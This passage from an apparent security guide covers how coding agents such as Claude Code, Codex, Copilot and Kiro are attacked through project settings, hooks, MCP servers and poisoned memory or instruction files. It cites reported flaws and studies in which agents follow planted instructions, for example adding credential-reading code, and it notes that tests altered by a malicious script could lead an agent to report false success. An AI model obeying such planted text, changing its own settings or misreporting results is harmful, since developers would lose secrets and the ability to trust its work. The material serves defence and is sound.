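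The vendors disagreed about how serious these problems were. Cursor and OpenAI patched the flaws Pillar reported in their products. Google rated its two Antigravity flaws as hard to exploit and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. An attacker needs the developer to open a malicious project or the agent to read planted text, but both happen in ordinary work.

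Pillar's rule is hard to apply because developers eventually run most of the code an agent writes. A team can't make the whole project read-only, but it can run the project inside the same boundary as the agent until someone has reviewed the changes, and keep programs outside that boundary from running project files automatically.

### Choosing a sandbox, a container or a remote machine

The boundary can enclose individual commands, the whole agent or an entire computer:

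| Boundary | What it encloses | What an attacker could still affect | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start | The project folder, and anything that file tools, MCP servers or hooks can reach | Everyday work with a developer present |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process | The project, and any settings folders the runtime can write to | Unattended work without a container |
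| Container | The agent and its tools, with separate files and network rules | Anything the team makes available inside the container | A standard setup for a team |
| Virtual machine or cloud session | The agent and a separate operating system | The code and credentials the team gives that machine | Unfamiliar projects and long unattended work |

A container shares the host's kernel, the central part of the operating system, while a virtual machine has its own, so an attacker who finds a kernel flaw is more likely to escape from a container than from a virtual machine. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation and says that its command sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work. If a developer turns off all permission prompts, Anthropic advises running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

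A strong boundary does little to protect secrets that the team puts inside it. OpenAI publishes an example container with a firewall for running Codex, but warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's login details, if Codex runs there with full access. The network list therefore matters as much in a container as on the developer's machine.

Cloud services can keep some credentials out of the agent's reach. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the developer's GitHub token and gives the session a more limited credential. Codex's cloud version starts with a setup phase that installs packages and can use the network and any secrets the team has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the team has enabled internet access. A malicious package could still read the secrets during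 installation.

Running the agent elsewhere also doesn't make its code safe to run. If a developer downloads the finished branch and runs it on a laptop, any harmful code in it runs with the laptop's access. When an agent has worked unattended on a local machine, Anthropic advises reviewing every path it could write to.

### A policy for installing packages and running tests

Suppose the four developers with the booking website want their agent to install dependencies and run the tests without interruptions. Both commands can run code written by strangers, so the policy gives these commands little access and no real secrets.

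| | Installing packages | Running tests |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `npm ci` | `npm test` |
| Files it can read | The project and the system files it needs; no home folder or `.env` files | The same |
| Files it can write | The project and a temporary folder, except protected settings | The same |
| Hosts it can contact | The package registry | None |
| Secrets | None | Invented values for the test system |
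| What runs without asking | The versions already recorded in the project | All tests that work within these limits |
| What the user has to approve | A new package, a changed version or another host | A connection to an outside test service |
| What the harness refuses | Running outside the sandbox, or reading stored credentials | The same |

The command `npm ci` installs the exact versions listed in the project's lockfile, and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of packages. This keeps the agent from quietly choosing a newer version during a routine installation. But the agent can edit both files, so the team should compare them with the last reviewed commit before the installation starts. The team can also turn off npm's installation scripts if none of the packages need them.

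#### Setting it up

In Codex, the team can write a permission profile that allows network access only to the registry, and a second profile for the tests that allows no network access. The team should not create an allow rule for `npm ci`, because the rule would let the installation scripts run outside the sandbox.

The team turns on Claude Code's sandbox, blocks reading outside the project, disables unsandboxed retries and stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable. The file tools need separate permission rules for `.env` files. If the registry is on the permanent list of allowed hosts, both the installation and the tests can contact it. In auto mode, the team can leave the registry off that list and let the classifier approve access only for the installation.

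Tests that need a database are harder to run in a sandbox. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't directly reach a database running outside the sandbox on the same computer. On macOS, Claude Code has a setting that allows this, but it opens every local port, including those used by unrelated services. Allowing Docker commands to run outside the sandbox is even riskier, because the agent may be able to edit the file that specifies what Docker starts. The safest solution for the booking website is a disposable virtual machine that contains the agent, the database and some invented bookings.

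If the project uses a private registry, installing packages requires a key. The team can create a key that only allows package downloads and mask it, so that installation scripts get a placeholder and the proxy sends the real key only to that registry.

The developers then need to check that the limits work. They can ask the agent to create a harmless file in the home folder, read a fake key and contact a host not on the list. All three attempts should fail. In Claude Code, they should have the agent run these tests, because commands a user types at the tool's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a command for testing its sandbox and another for checking which rules match.

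#### What could still go wrong

Suppose one of the recorded packages is malicious, and its installation script tries to read login keys, send them to an attacker and add a command that runs when the computer starts. The file limits stop the script from reading the keys and adding the command. The network limit stops it from sending data to the attacker, unless it can do so through the package registry.

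The script can still read the project's code, which could be serious if the repository is private. It can delete uncommitted work, so developers should commit or back up their changes before the agent starts. It can also change the tests so they always pass, and the agent may then report success without detecting the change.

The most serious remaining risk is that the script adds harmful code to the website or one of its installed packages. The tests run that code without network access or real secrets, so it may do nothing noticeable. The code becomes dangerous when a developer runs the website on an ordinary laptop or the team publishes it. A reviewer can find changes to the source code in version control, but Git usually ignores the folder that holds installed packages, so the developers should delete that folder after the agent finishes. Reinstalling the same packages would bring back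 the malicious one, so they should also run the website inside the sandbox or on the disposable machine until they have reviewed the dependencies.

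## Protecting configuration that can run code

Hooks and local MCP servers run outside the command sandbox, so a team also has to protect the settings files that define them. A dangerous setting can come with a stranger's project, or planted text can lead the agent to write one.

### Which settings lead to execution

Some of these settings belong to the coding tool and others to the editor around it. Editor settings can include tasks, which are saved commands, such as one that starts a local web server. Some editors can run a task automatically when the user opens a folder.

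| Setting | When it takes effect | Is the model involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | At a set event, such as the start of a session | No. A tool call can trigger a hook, but the model cannot choose or skip it |
| MCP server start command | When the tool starts | No. The model uses the server's tools only afterwards |
| Editor task | When the developer runs it, or when the folder opens | No |
| Location of a helper program | When the editor next uses that program | No |
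| Environment variable that redirects traffic | At the first request to the model's provider | No. The harness sends the request to another server |
| Auto-approval | As soon as the tool reads the changed setting | Yes. The model chooses commands, and the harness no longer asks about them |

Redirecting traffic gives whoever controls the new server the developer's login key and the contents of each request. It does not run a command by itself, but the server could send back tool calls in place of the model's.

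According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run hooks when a session starts or ends, when the user submits a prompt, and before or after a tool call. A hook can also answer permission prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* gives the example of a hook that automatically approves `npm test`. Reviewers should treat such a hook as a permission rule as well as a command.

Careful personal settings may not protect a developer from a project's settings. In Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a project's settings override the user's own, according to Microsoft's *User and workspace settings*. Claude Code combines hooks from all settings levels, so a project's hooks run in addition to the developer's unless an administrator has blocked them.

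### How shared settings let a stranger in

Teams share Claude Code's project settings through `.claude/settings.json`, an ordinary file in the repository. Anyone with commit access can therefore define a hook that runs on every colleague's machine, as Donenfeld and Vanunu point out in *Caught in the Hook* (2026).

An outsider can get the same result through a pull request. Suppose a contributor to the booking website corrects the date display and adds a hook that supposedly formats the code. A maintainer reviews the date fix carefully but only skims the settings. After the merge, all four developers download the hook, and it runs on each laptop when they next start the agent. It could run before the merge if a maintainer downloads the proposed branch to test it and starts the agent in a folder the tool already trusts.

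Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that reviewers tend to see these files as project descriptions rather than code. A malicious entry can also look normal. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) notes that a poisoned settings file differs from a clean one only in the command it names. Tenable sells security software, but a team can easily check this claim by comparing two such files.

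### Check Point's three flaws in Claude Code

Between July and October 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu, researchers at the security company Check Point, reported three flaws that let attackers use a project's settings against the developer who opened it.

For the first test, the researchers added a session-start hook that opened the calculator. Claude Code showed its trust dialog, which contained a warning about reading files and a statement that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Claude Code normally asked before running a shell command, so they expected another prompt for the hook, but the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the dialog. Nothing in the dialog's wording indicated that trusting the folder would also run the project's hooks.

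Anthropic replaced the dialog with a clearer one, which mentioned that commands in the project's MCP configuration might run. The researchers then found that project settings could approve the project's own MCP servers in advance, so the servers' commands ran before the user answered the dialog.

The third flaw exposed the developer's API key, the secret that identifies an account to Anthropic. Project settings could change where Claude Code sent its requests, and Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the full key, before the developer had decided whether to trust the folder.

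| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Public record | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran without a separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, 29 August 2025 | The trust dialog describes the risk more clearly |
| MCP servers started before approval | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | CVE-2025-59536, 3 October 2025 | Servers wait for the user's approval |
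| Requests exposed the API key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | CVE-2026-21852, 21 January 2026 | Requests wait until the user trusts the folder |

Check Point published the full case on 25 February 2026. The CVE record for the MCP flaw, *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (CVE Program, 2025), lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version. The record for the key leak, *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (CVE Program, 2026), lists 2.0.65. Neither record listed any known exploitation when it was published.

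The second and third fixes are stronger than the first because they work even if the developer never reads the dialog. The first fix only improves the warning, so a developer who accepts the dialog can still start a malicious hook. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed how often people approve things they should refuse.

The key leak has a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, against 8.7 for the MCP flaw, but it could be more damaging for some teams. Check Point showed that a stolen key could give an attacker access to files that other developers had uploaded to a shared workspace, whereas the other flaws compromised one developer's machine at a time.

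Other tools have had similar weaknesses. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, a project's MCP entries could run commands at startup without the user's permission (CVE-2025-61260), according to The Hacker News (2025). Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, could run code when a user opened a malicious project (CVE-2026-4295). According to AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026), version 0.8.0 fixes the flaw.

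### Agents that change their own settings

A project that is harmless when the developer opens it can also become dangerous during the session if planted text leads the agent to change its own settings.

#### GitHub Copilot in 2025

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack on Copilot in VS Code. Copilot could edit project files without asking, and one project setting turned off every confirmation. Planted text could lead Copilot to change that setting and then run shell commands. The change took effect immediately, without a restart.

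Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking it, released a fix in August. He also warned that an agent could edit the settings of another agent used in the same project. Protecting only the active tool's files would not prevent this.

The correct number for this flaw is CVE-2025-53773, though some accounts give it as CVE-2025-62222. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) credits Rehberger and two other finders under the correct number. CVE-2025-62222 is a separate flaw that requires the user to enable a particular mode on a malicious GitHub issue. According to Microsoft's *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), version 0.32.5 of the Copilot Chat extension fixed that flaw in November.

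The advisory for CVE-2025-53773 lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected and version 17.14.12 as the fix. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a different program, and the advisory doesn't list a fixed version for it. Teams that use VS Code should therefore test directly whether the attack works in their version.

#### Kiro in 2026

Kiro's flaw, CVE-2026-10591, involved an editor task instead of the auto-approval setting. Planted text could make the agent save a task that ran the next time the developer opened the folder (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, 2026). The harmful command therefore ran after the session that created it, possibly days later. If the developer committed the task file, it could also reach colleagues.

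The researchers work for Cymulate, which sells attack simulations, but Amazon confirmed the problem. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a bulletin published on 2 June, lists every version of Kiro before 0.11 as affected and offers no workaround. Since version 0.11, Kiro has asked for explicit approval before the agent changes such files.

Both cases show why a trust decision made once per folder is not enough. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, when Tenable reported an injection through file names in Copilot Chat, GitHub declined to fix it because it expected VS Code's folder trust feature to prevent the attack. That position is reasonable if the malicious file was in the project when the developer chose to trust it, but much weaker if the agent reads the malicious text later, for example on a web page, because the developer had no chance to consider that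 text.

### The IDEsaster survey

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a set of more than 30 flaws he found over six months in AI coding editors and extensions. According to The Hacker News, 24 of them had CVE numbers. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

Marzouk looked for attacks in which an injection takes control of the agent, the agent uses a tool that needs no approval, and an ordinary editor feature then leaks data or runs code. In one, the agent changes the editor setting that specifies where a helper program is, so the editor starts the attacker's program instead. In another, the agent writes a file that causes the editor to send private data in a request to the attacker's server.

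Marzouk found attacks that worked in every AI editor he tested. He argues that vendors overlooked the editor itself because its features had seemed safe for years. A team is still exposed if it protects an agent's hooks and permissions but lets the agent edit `.vscode` or `.idea`.

The survey is one researcher's work, and its total of 24 CVEs counts affected products as well as distinct weaknesses. The Hacker News describes three kinds of attack that together account for ten of the CVEs, because Marzouk found the same attack in several products. The total also doesn't measure how often an injection would cause a current model to make the necessary change.

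Two of those three attacks work only if the agent can write files without approval, which many tools allow by default inside the project folder. Anthropic responded to two of the attacks with a security warning in Claude Code. Some other cases have no CVE number.

### Securing the settings

The following steps start with a project from someone else and end with changes to the team's own repository. No single step covers both.

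#### Inspect a project before opening it

A developer should read the settings on the code host's website or in a plain text viewer, because opening the folder in the usual editor may run code before the developer has reviewed it. The files and folders to check include `.claude`, `.codex`, `.cursor`, `.gemini`, `.vscode`, `.idea`, `.mcp.json`, `.env` and any file ending in `.code-workspace`. Many of these names start with a dot, so file browsers may hide them.

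The important configuration entries are commands, program paths, web addresses and anything that grants approval in advance. For example, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` controls where Claude Code sends its requests. If an entry starts a script, the developer has to read the script too. If nobody can explain an entry, the developer should open the project on a disposable virtual machine.

Reading the settings does not reveal every way a project can run code. Kalendarov and colleagues found that several tools on Windows could run a program file supplied with the project, in one case before the trust prompt appeared.

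#### Allow nothing to run before trust

The vendor has to provide this protection, but the team can make sure it runs a version that has it. Claude Code 2.0.65 and later include the fixes for all three Check Point flaws, and Kiro 0.11 and later include the fixes described here. In Claude Code, an administrator can set `requiredMinimumVersion` to stop older versions from starting. The setting does not close sessions already running, so developers may need to restart theirs. A build pipeline needs different protection because nobody is there to answer a trust dialog.

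#### Keep the agent from writing to settings

The agent should not be able to create or change any file that the harness or editor treats as configuration. This includes files that don't exist yet, since Copilot could create a missing settings file. It also includes personal settings in the home folder and the settings of every other agent the team uses.

The protected paths in Claude Code's sandbox apply to shell commands, so its file tools need matching deny rules. If a coding tool has no deny rules, the team can require approval for edits to these paths. These restrictions are somewhat inconvenient when a developer wants help with an editor task, but they can paste in the agent's suggestion.

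#### Enforce the important settings centrally

An organisation can apply Claude Code's managed settings to every developer's machine. These settings take precedence over command-line options and project settings, according to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*. An administrator can deliver them from Anthropic's servers, through device-management software, or as a file in a system folder.

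Several of them close the routes described above:

- `allowManagedHooksOnly` blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins.
- `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects.
- `disableBypassPermissionsMode` turns off the mode that skips permission prompts.
- `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` limits MCP servers to the administrator's list.

The last setting does little unless the administrator also supplies an allowlist. Without one, Anthropic says, Claude Code normally loads every server that is not on the denylist. Blocking project hooks also disables useful ones, such as formatters, so the administrator has to add those to the managed settings.

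Organisations that deliver settings in more than one way can lose protection by accident. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most settings from the others, without a warning. A company that keeps its hook restriction in a local file could therefore switch it off by adding an unrelated server policy. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read a settings file on the developer's machine. On Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux inside Windows, the user can edit the folder that holds the managed settings file.

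Codex has a counterpart called `requirements.toml`, which PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* covers alongside Claude Code's file.

#### Ask again when settings change

Claude Code triggers a ConfigChange event when another program or an editor modifies settings or skills during a session. A hook for this event can record the change or, according to Anthropic, stop it from taking effect. The hook belongs in managed settings, where a project cannot disable it. Anthropic's description mentions outside programs and editors, so the team should test whether the event also covers edits by the agent.

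The hook cannot catch a change made while Claude Code is closed. To catch those, the team can record a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for each approved settings file. Before the agent starts, a script compares the current hashes with the approved ones and flags any difference for a person to review. Tenable recommends this check for build pipelines, but it also works on a laptop. The script and the approved hashes have to be stored where the agent can't change them.

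#### Require named reviewers

Changes to shared settings need approval from someone who understands what code those settings can run. Code hosts such as GitHub let a team name owners for particular files and block a merge until an owner approves. The file that lists the owners needs the same protection, or someone could change the owners in one pull request and the settings in the next.

Repository review cannot protect a developer's personal settings, because they are in the home folder and never appear in a pull request. The worm that Tenable analysed wrote hooks into these settings. Only the file restrictions, central settings and hash checks apply to them.

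### Testing the controls

The team can test all of this with a small project on a disposable machine. The project contains a hook, an MCP entry and an editor task that each create an empty file with a different name, plus a setting that redirects the tool's traffic to a server the team controls. The machine holds only a fake API key.

| Control | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Give the project to a colleague who does not know what it contains | The colleague finds all four settings without opening the folder in an editor |
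| Nothing before trust | Start the tool, wait several minutes without answering the trust dialog, then decline it | No new files appear, and the team's server receives nothing |
| Settings the agent cannot write | Ask the agent to edit one settings file and create another, first with its file tool and then with a shell command | The harness refuses or asks for approval in every permission mode the team uses |
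| Central enforcement | Run `/status` in Claude Code, then trust the project | The expected source appears, and the project's hook and MCP server do not run |
| Asking again | Change one setting during a session and another between sessions | The developer receives a warning about both |
| Named reviewers | Propose a harmless settings change and have an unlisted colleague approve it | The code host still blocks the merge |

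The team should also run the trust test once with the central restrictions turned off and accept the dialog. The files that then appear show what a developer agrees to by accepting, which may be more than the dialog's wording suggests.

The team should repeat the tests after updates, including updates that fix a flaw in the same feature. Eight days after Anthropic finished fixing the trust dialog for hooks, Check Point reported that MCP servers could start before the user approved them.

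## Protecting instruction and memory files

Unlike hooks, instruction and memory files affect a session only if the model follows them. They are still worth attacking, because a false rule about how to build a project can look just like a real one.

### How the files load and who writes them

In Claude Code, people write the CLAUDE.md files and Claude writes the memory files, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Claude saves a note when it judges that the information would help in a later conversation, typically the user's preferences, corrections, or decisions that the code does not show. This feature is on by default. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar feature in Codex, which is off by default and writes its notes in the background after a session has been idle for a while. GitHub says Copilot's memory stores facts about a repository and shares them with everyone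 who uses the feature in that repository.

| File or store | Who writes it | When it loads | Who else receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the project | The team | Every session | Everyone who downloads the repository |
| CLAUDE.md in the home folder | The developer | Every session, in all projects | Nobody |
| Claude Code's memory files | Claude | The start of MEMORY.md in every session, other notes when Claude opens them | Nobody |
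| AGENTS.md in the project | The team | When Codex starts | Everyone who downloads the repository |
| Codex memories | Codex | Later sessions, if the developer has turned them on | Nobody |
| Copilot's repository facts | Copilot | At the start of a session | Everyone who uses Copilot's memory in that repository |

A reviewer who reads only CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md can miss text that the agent loads. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, which can import more, up to four levels deep. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's CLAUDE.md imports something from outside the working folder, but it normally doesn't ask about imports in the CLAUDE.md in the developer's home folder. If a folder contains AGENTS.override.md, Codex reads that file and ignores the AGENTS.md beside it, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

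Claude Code and Codex both let a team check which files loaded. In Claude Code, the `/context` command lists them, and a hook for the `InstructionsLoaded` event can log each file and why it loaded. Codex records them in a log file.

The agent treats instruction and memory files as authoritative because of where the harness puts them in the context. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Codex handles AGENTS.md similarly. The model usually can't tell from the text who last edited the file.

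Claude may still ignore a line in CLAUDE.md. This hurts defenders more than attackers, because a planted rule may need to work only once, while a rule against reading secret keys has to work every time.

### Cisco's attack on Claude Code's memory

In the 2026 demonstration by Cisco, the attack began with a routine request. The user asked Claude Code to set up a repository, and Claude offered to install the npm packages it needed. The user accepted the trust dialog and approved the installation. A script in one package then ran with the user's permissions and made three changes:

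- It overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on the machine.
- It added a hook to the user's settings that put text into Claude's context before every prompt.
- It changed the shell's startup file so that automatic memory would come back on if the user had turned it off.

The researchers, Idan Habler and Amy Chang, first planted a harmless instruction to start every reply with a set phrase, and Claude complied each time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key. Claude gave no warning and recommended a source file that would go into the repository.

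In the version the researchers tested, the first 200 lines of the memory files went into the system prompt, which has more authority than a user's message. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This gives a planted note less authority, but MEMORY.md still loads, and a script can still edit it.

Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the machine's user, and any script running as that user, as fully trusted. Such scripts are allowed to change settings and memories by design, and users are responsible for checking the packages they install. OpenAI similarly warns in *Chronicle* that other programs on the computer can access the files of a Codex feature that builds memories from screen captures.

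Anthropic is right that a malicious script with the user's full access could steal keys directly, and no memory format would prevent that. But the user who approved installing a package for one project had not agreed to change the agent's guidance in every project, and a few false sentences in a notes file are harder to notice than a new program. The most useful fix is to run the installation inside the sandbox. The sandbox's default write limits would have stopped the script from changing the memory files, the user's settings or the shell's startup file, which are all in the home folder.

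OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, calls this category Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06). It covers attacker-controlled content that an agent keeps and continues to trust. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* presents the Cisco case as a clear example. Its author co-leads the category and worked on the Cisco research, so the article doesn't independently confirm the finding.

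### How often agents follow a planted instruction

Cisco showed that the attack was possible but didn't measure how often different models would follow planted instructions. Gadgil and colleagues measured this in July 2026, using Claude Code with two Claude models and Codex with two GPT models. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with a small Python project and notes on coding and personal finance. They planted an instruction in one of the workspace files, then gave the agent an ordinary task that did not mention it.

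The attacker had one of three goals, and the researchers put each in the file where it would look most natural:

- For credential theft, CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md told the agent to add code that reads the user's private login key to every new Python file.
- For a risky installation, a file of tool preferences asked for a package version with known security flaws.
- For advertising, a file of general behaviour rules told the agent to recommend a particular credit card.

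The researchers ran ten single-session trials for each model and goal. They also ran ten sequences of three sessions, in which the agent kept its files while doing a relevant task, an unrelated one and another relevant one. In the table, "followed" is the share of single sessions in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and "survived" is the share of sequences that ended with the instruction still in the files.

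| Model | Credential theft | Risky installation | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Followed 80%, survived 100% | Followed 100%, survived 100% | Followed 10%, survived 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Followed 0%, survived 100% | Followed 90%, survived 100% | Followed 0%, survived 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | Followed 30%, survived 0% | Followed 0%, survived 100% | Followed 40%, survived 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Followed 0%, survived 20% | Followed 80%, survived 100% | Followed 100%, survived 100% |

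Opus 4.7 never carried out the credential theft, but it left the instruction in place in all ten sequences. GPT-5.5 also refused every time, and in eight of ten sequences the instruction was gone by the end. GPT-5.5 sometimes replaced it with a rule against exposing secrets. A test that counted only successful attacks would have rated the two models equally, even though Opus left the next session exposed.

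The instruction survived in an average of 92% of sequences with the Claude models and 62% with the GPT models across the three goals. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order, but the paper's table supports these figures.

The 0% for GPT-5.2 on the risky installation is misleading. The model did not run the command, but it treated the instruction as legitimate. In one case it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md and left the installation to the user. This put a line that the agent might never have read again into a file that loads in every session.

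Planted instructions can also spread into a project's code. In the repeated credential test, Haiku followed the instruction in 60% of first sessions and 100% of last sessions. Gadgil and colleagues explain that the first session had put the key-reading code into a project file, so it looked like normal practice by the last session.

An obvious attack sometimes protected the agent from a subtler one. Opus installed the flawed package in 70–90% of trials in every arrangement except the one where an earlier session had contained the credential instruction, in which it never installed the package. The researchers suggest that the credential instruction made the model more suspicious. If so, an attacker who tries only the subtler attack would be more likely to succeed with it than one who tries both.

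#### What the trials leave open

Each goal had its own file, so the results can't show whether a model resisted the goal or paid less attention to the file. Ten trials is also a small sample, because if a model never follows an instruction in ten independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of following it is still about 26%. Haiku's rate for the same first session was 80% in one batch and 60% in another. There is stronger evidence that Opus refuses to steal credentials, because it also refused in the 60 relevant sessions of the longer sequences. However, those sessions all used the same instruction.

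Gadgil and colleagues warn that an instruction a strong model leaves behind could later affect a weaker model, for example when a user nearing a usage limit switches to a cheaper one. Haiku's results make this plausible, but no trial switched models partway through. All four models tested also have newer versions.

### How planted text gets into memory

The trials began with the instruction already in the file because outside text rarely made the agents overwrite their own files, even though the workspace told the agent to save anything useful without asking. Gadgil and colleagues do not report how often it did. Two other studies had more success with different kinds of memory.

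In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built web-browsing agents that either kept a rolling record of recent activity or retrieved relevant entries from a database. The agents read a poisoned web page during ordinary tasks and later worked on unrelated ones. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the memory held the raw history. Having the agent condense its experience before saving it reduced the rate to about 3–15%.

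Three prompt-based defences, including spotlighting and sandwich prompting, left the success rate above 60%. The spotlighting prompt marked the web page as untrusted but not the retrieved memory, so a planted instruction lost that mark once the agent saved it. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, and the database agents went through 300 rounds of tasks designed to expose them to the attack, so the rates are weak evidence of what one malicious page would do to a current coding agent.

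*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in memory of Claude Code and OpenClaw, running each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first session, the agent read a business file containing a false rule, such as the wrong destination for a payment. The researchers then removed the file and gave the agent a legitimate task in a new session. They ran each of the benchmark's 288 cases three times. In 192 of the cases, the rule was in outside material.

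| Product and model | False rules saved | Saved rules followed later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5 | 83% | 75% |
| OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 76% |
| Claude Code with GPT-5 | 92% | 63% |
| Claude Code with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 59% |

In about 56% of the later sessions, the agent followed the saved rule, completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour. To catch this, a user would have had to notice the wrong detail in an otherwise normal result.

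The rate of saving was high because the first task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the researchers sent one follow-up message if it had not saved the rule. The agent therefore had good reason to think that the user wanted the rule saved. Claude Code also kept other files between sessions, so memory may not account for every later effect.

A smaller test in the same paper is more worrying because it used only one exposure and carried over only the memory. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model, had to rank products on a web page. The seller's text included an instruction to remember to put the lowest-scoring product first in future. Claude saved this instruction in 60% of trials and favoured the product in 42.5% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% after a clean page. This suggests that it can be fairly easy to make a small model save a bad note, even though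 making an agent rewrite its instruction file seems hard.

### What memory is worth

Turning memory off prevents bad notes but also loses useful ones. GitHub (2026) compared Copilot with and without memory in ordinary use. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on code reviews rose only from 75% to 77% with memory. GitHub sells Copilot, and a merged change is not always a good one, but the seven-point gain in merge rate is substantial.

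The evidence for instruction files is weaker. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that they did not significantly improve agents' performance on real programming tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared three ways of supplying them on 17 tasks with Codex and 15 with Claude. A review, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), classes both studies' results as null or conflicting. Tests of whether code works may miss other benefits, such as a consistent style. Still, a team probably loses little by deleting a doubtful line. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because Claude follows shorter files more consistently.

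### Controls and what they cost

#### Version control and diffs

Project instruction files belong in version control, where a diff (a line-by-line comparison of two versions) shows every change. The people who approve changes to shared settings can approve these too. They should also check imported files, override files and the `.claude/rules` folder. Whoever adds a new command, package version or web address should explain why, since the flawed package in Gadgil and colleagues' test looked like an ordinary project requirement. This takes little work because a project's rules seldom change.

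Memory files are harder to review because they are in the home folder and change often. A developer can keep the memory folder in a private Git repository and read the diff once a week, or after any session where the agent read text written by strangers. A bad note could still affect several sessions before anyone sees it. A script with the developer's access could also alter the repository, so the developer needs a copy elsewhere.

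#### Approval before writing

The same permission rules and sandbox limits that protect settings should require the agent to get approval before editing an instruction file. Asking users to approve every saved note is less practical, because they already approve most prompts without much thought. In the main *MemHarmBench* test, the user had asked the agent to adopt the conventions in the file, so they would probably have approved the bad note.

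It is easier to allow or block memory for a whole session. Codex has a setting, `memories.disable_on_external_context`, that keeps sessions with web searches or MCP tool calls out of memory. The agent then remembers nothing from its research sessions, which may be the ones where it learns most. OpenAI's description of the setting doesn't mention text in the project itself, so a poisoned README could still get a note into memory. In Claude Code, a developer can turn automatic memory off for one project or start a session without it.

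#### Recorded origin

A harness can record where each note came from and use that record to decide what the note may influence. The agent could then use a note from a web page as a source of facts, but not as a reason to run a command. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) explains that checking a note's wording is not enough, because a poisoned note may look harmless until something triggers it, and a web page rewritten in the agent's own words reads like the agent's own memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore bases a note's authority on the platform's records, not on what the note says.

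*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each memory entry and records which earlier entries influenced it. No attack succeeded in three sets of tests, but the tests used a fixed simulation to isolate the mechanism. The protection also depends on the system correctly recognising which entries influenced which.

Copilot already uses a simpler version. Each repository fact cites the code that supports it, and Copilot checks the citation against the current branch before using the fact. GitHub planted false facts with irrelevant or non-existent citations, and reports that the agents consistently caught and corrected them. An attacker who could also change the cited code might get a false fact past this check. Personal preferences have no code to check, so Copilot has to judge whether they still apply.

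Copilot creates repository facts only in response to actions by people with write access. But if a maintainer asks Copilot to review a stranger's pull request, Copilot might save a fact from it, since GitHub says facts can come from unmerged pull requests.

The gain from 83% to 90% came from a system with these checks, so memory can still be useful when its origin is recorded. Stricter designs may add more overhead. *The Price of Safety* (2026) examines how such defences affect ordinary work and token use, and *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) studies the overhead of origin checks across six models.

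#### Expiry

Copilot deletes facts and preferences that go unused for 28 days. Claude Code keeps its notes until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. Recent versions do record when Claude last wrote each note that has a header.

Waiting for a bad note to fade is not enough. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, the share of agents following a planted preference fell by only five percentage points after four unrelated sessions. Deleting notes after a deadline limits the damage more reliably, but Copilot may restart its 28-day limit whenever it successfully uses an entry, so a false note that keeps being used could last indefinitely. A fixed deadline prevents this but also deletes useful facts that come up only once or twice a year. Instruction files should be reviewed regularly rather than expire automatically, because a security rule could disappear with them.

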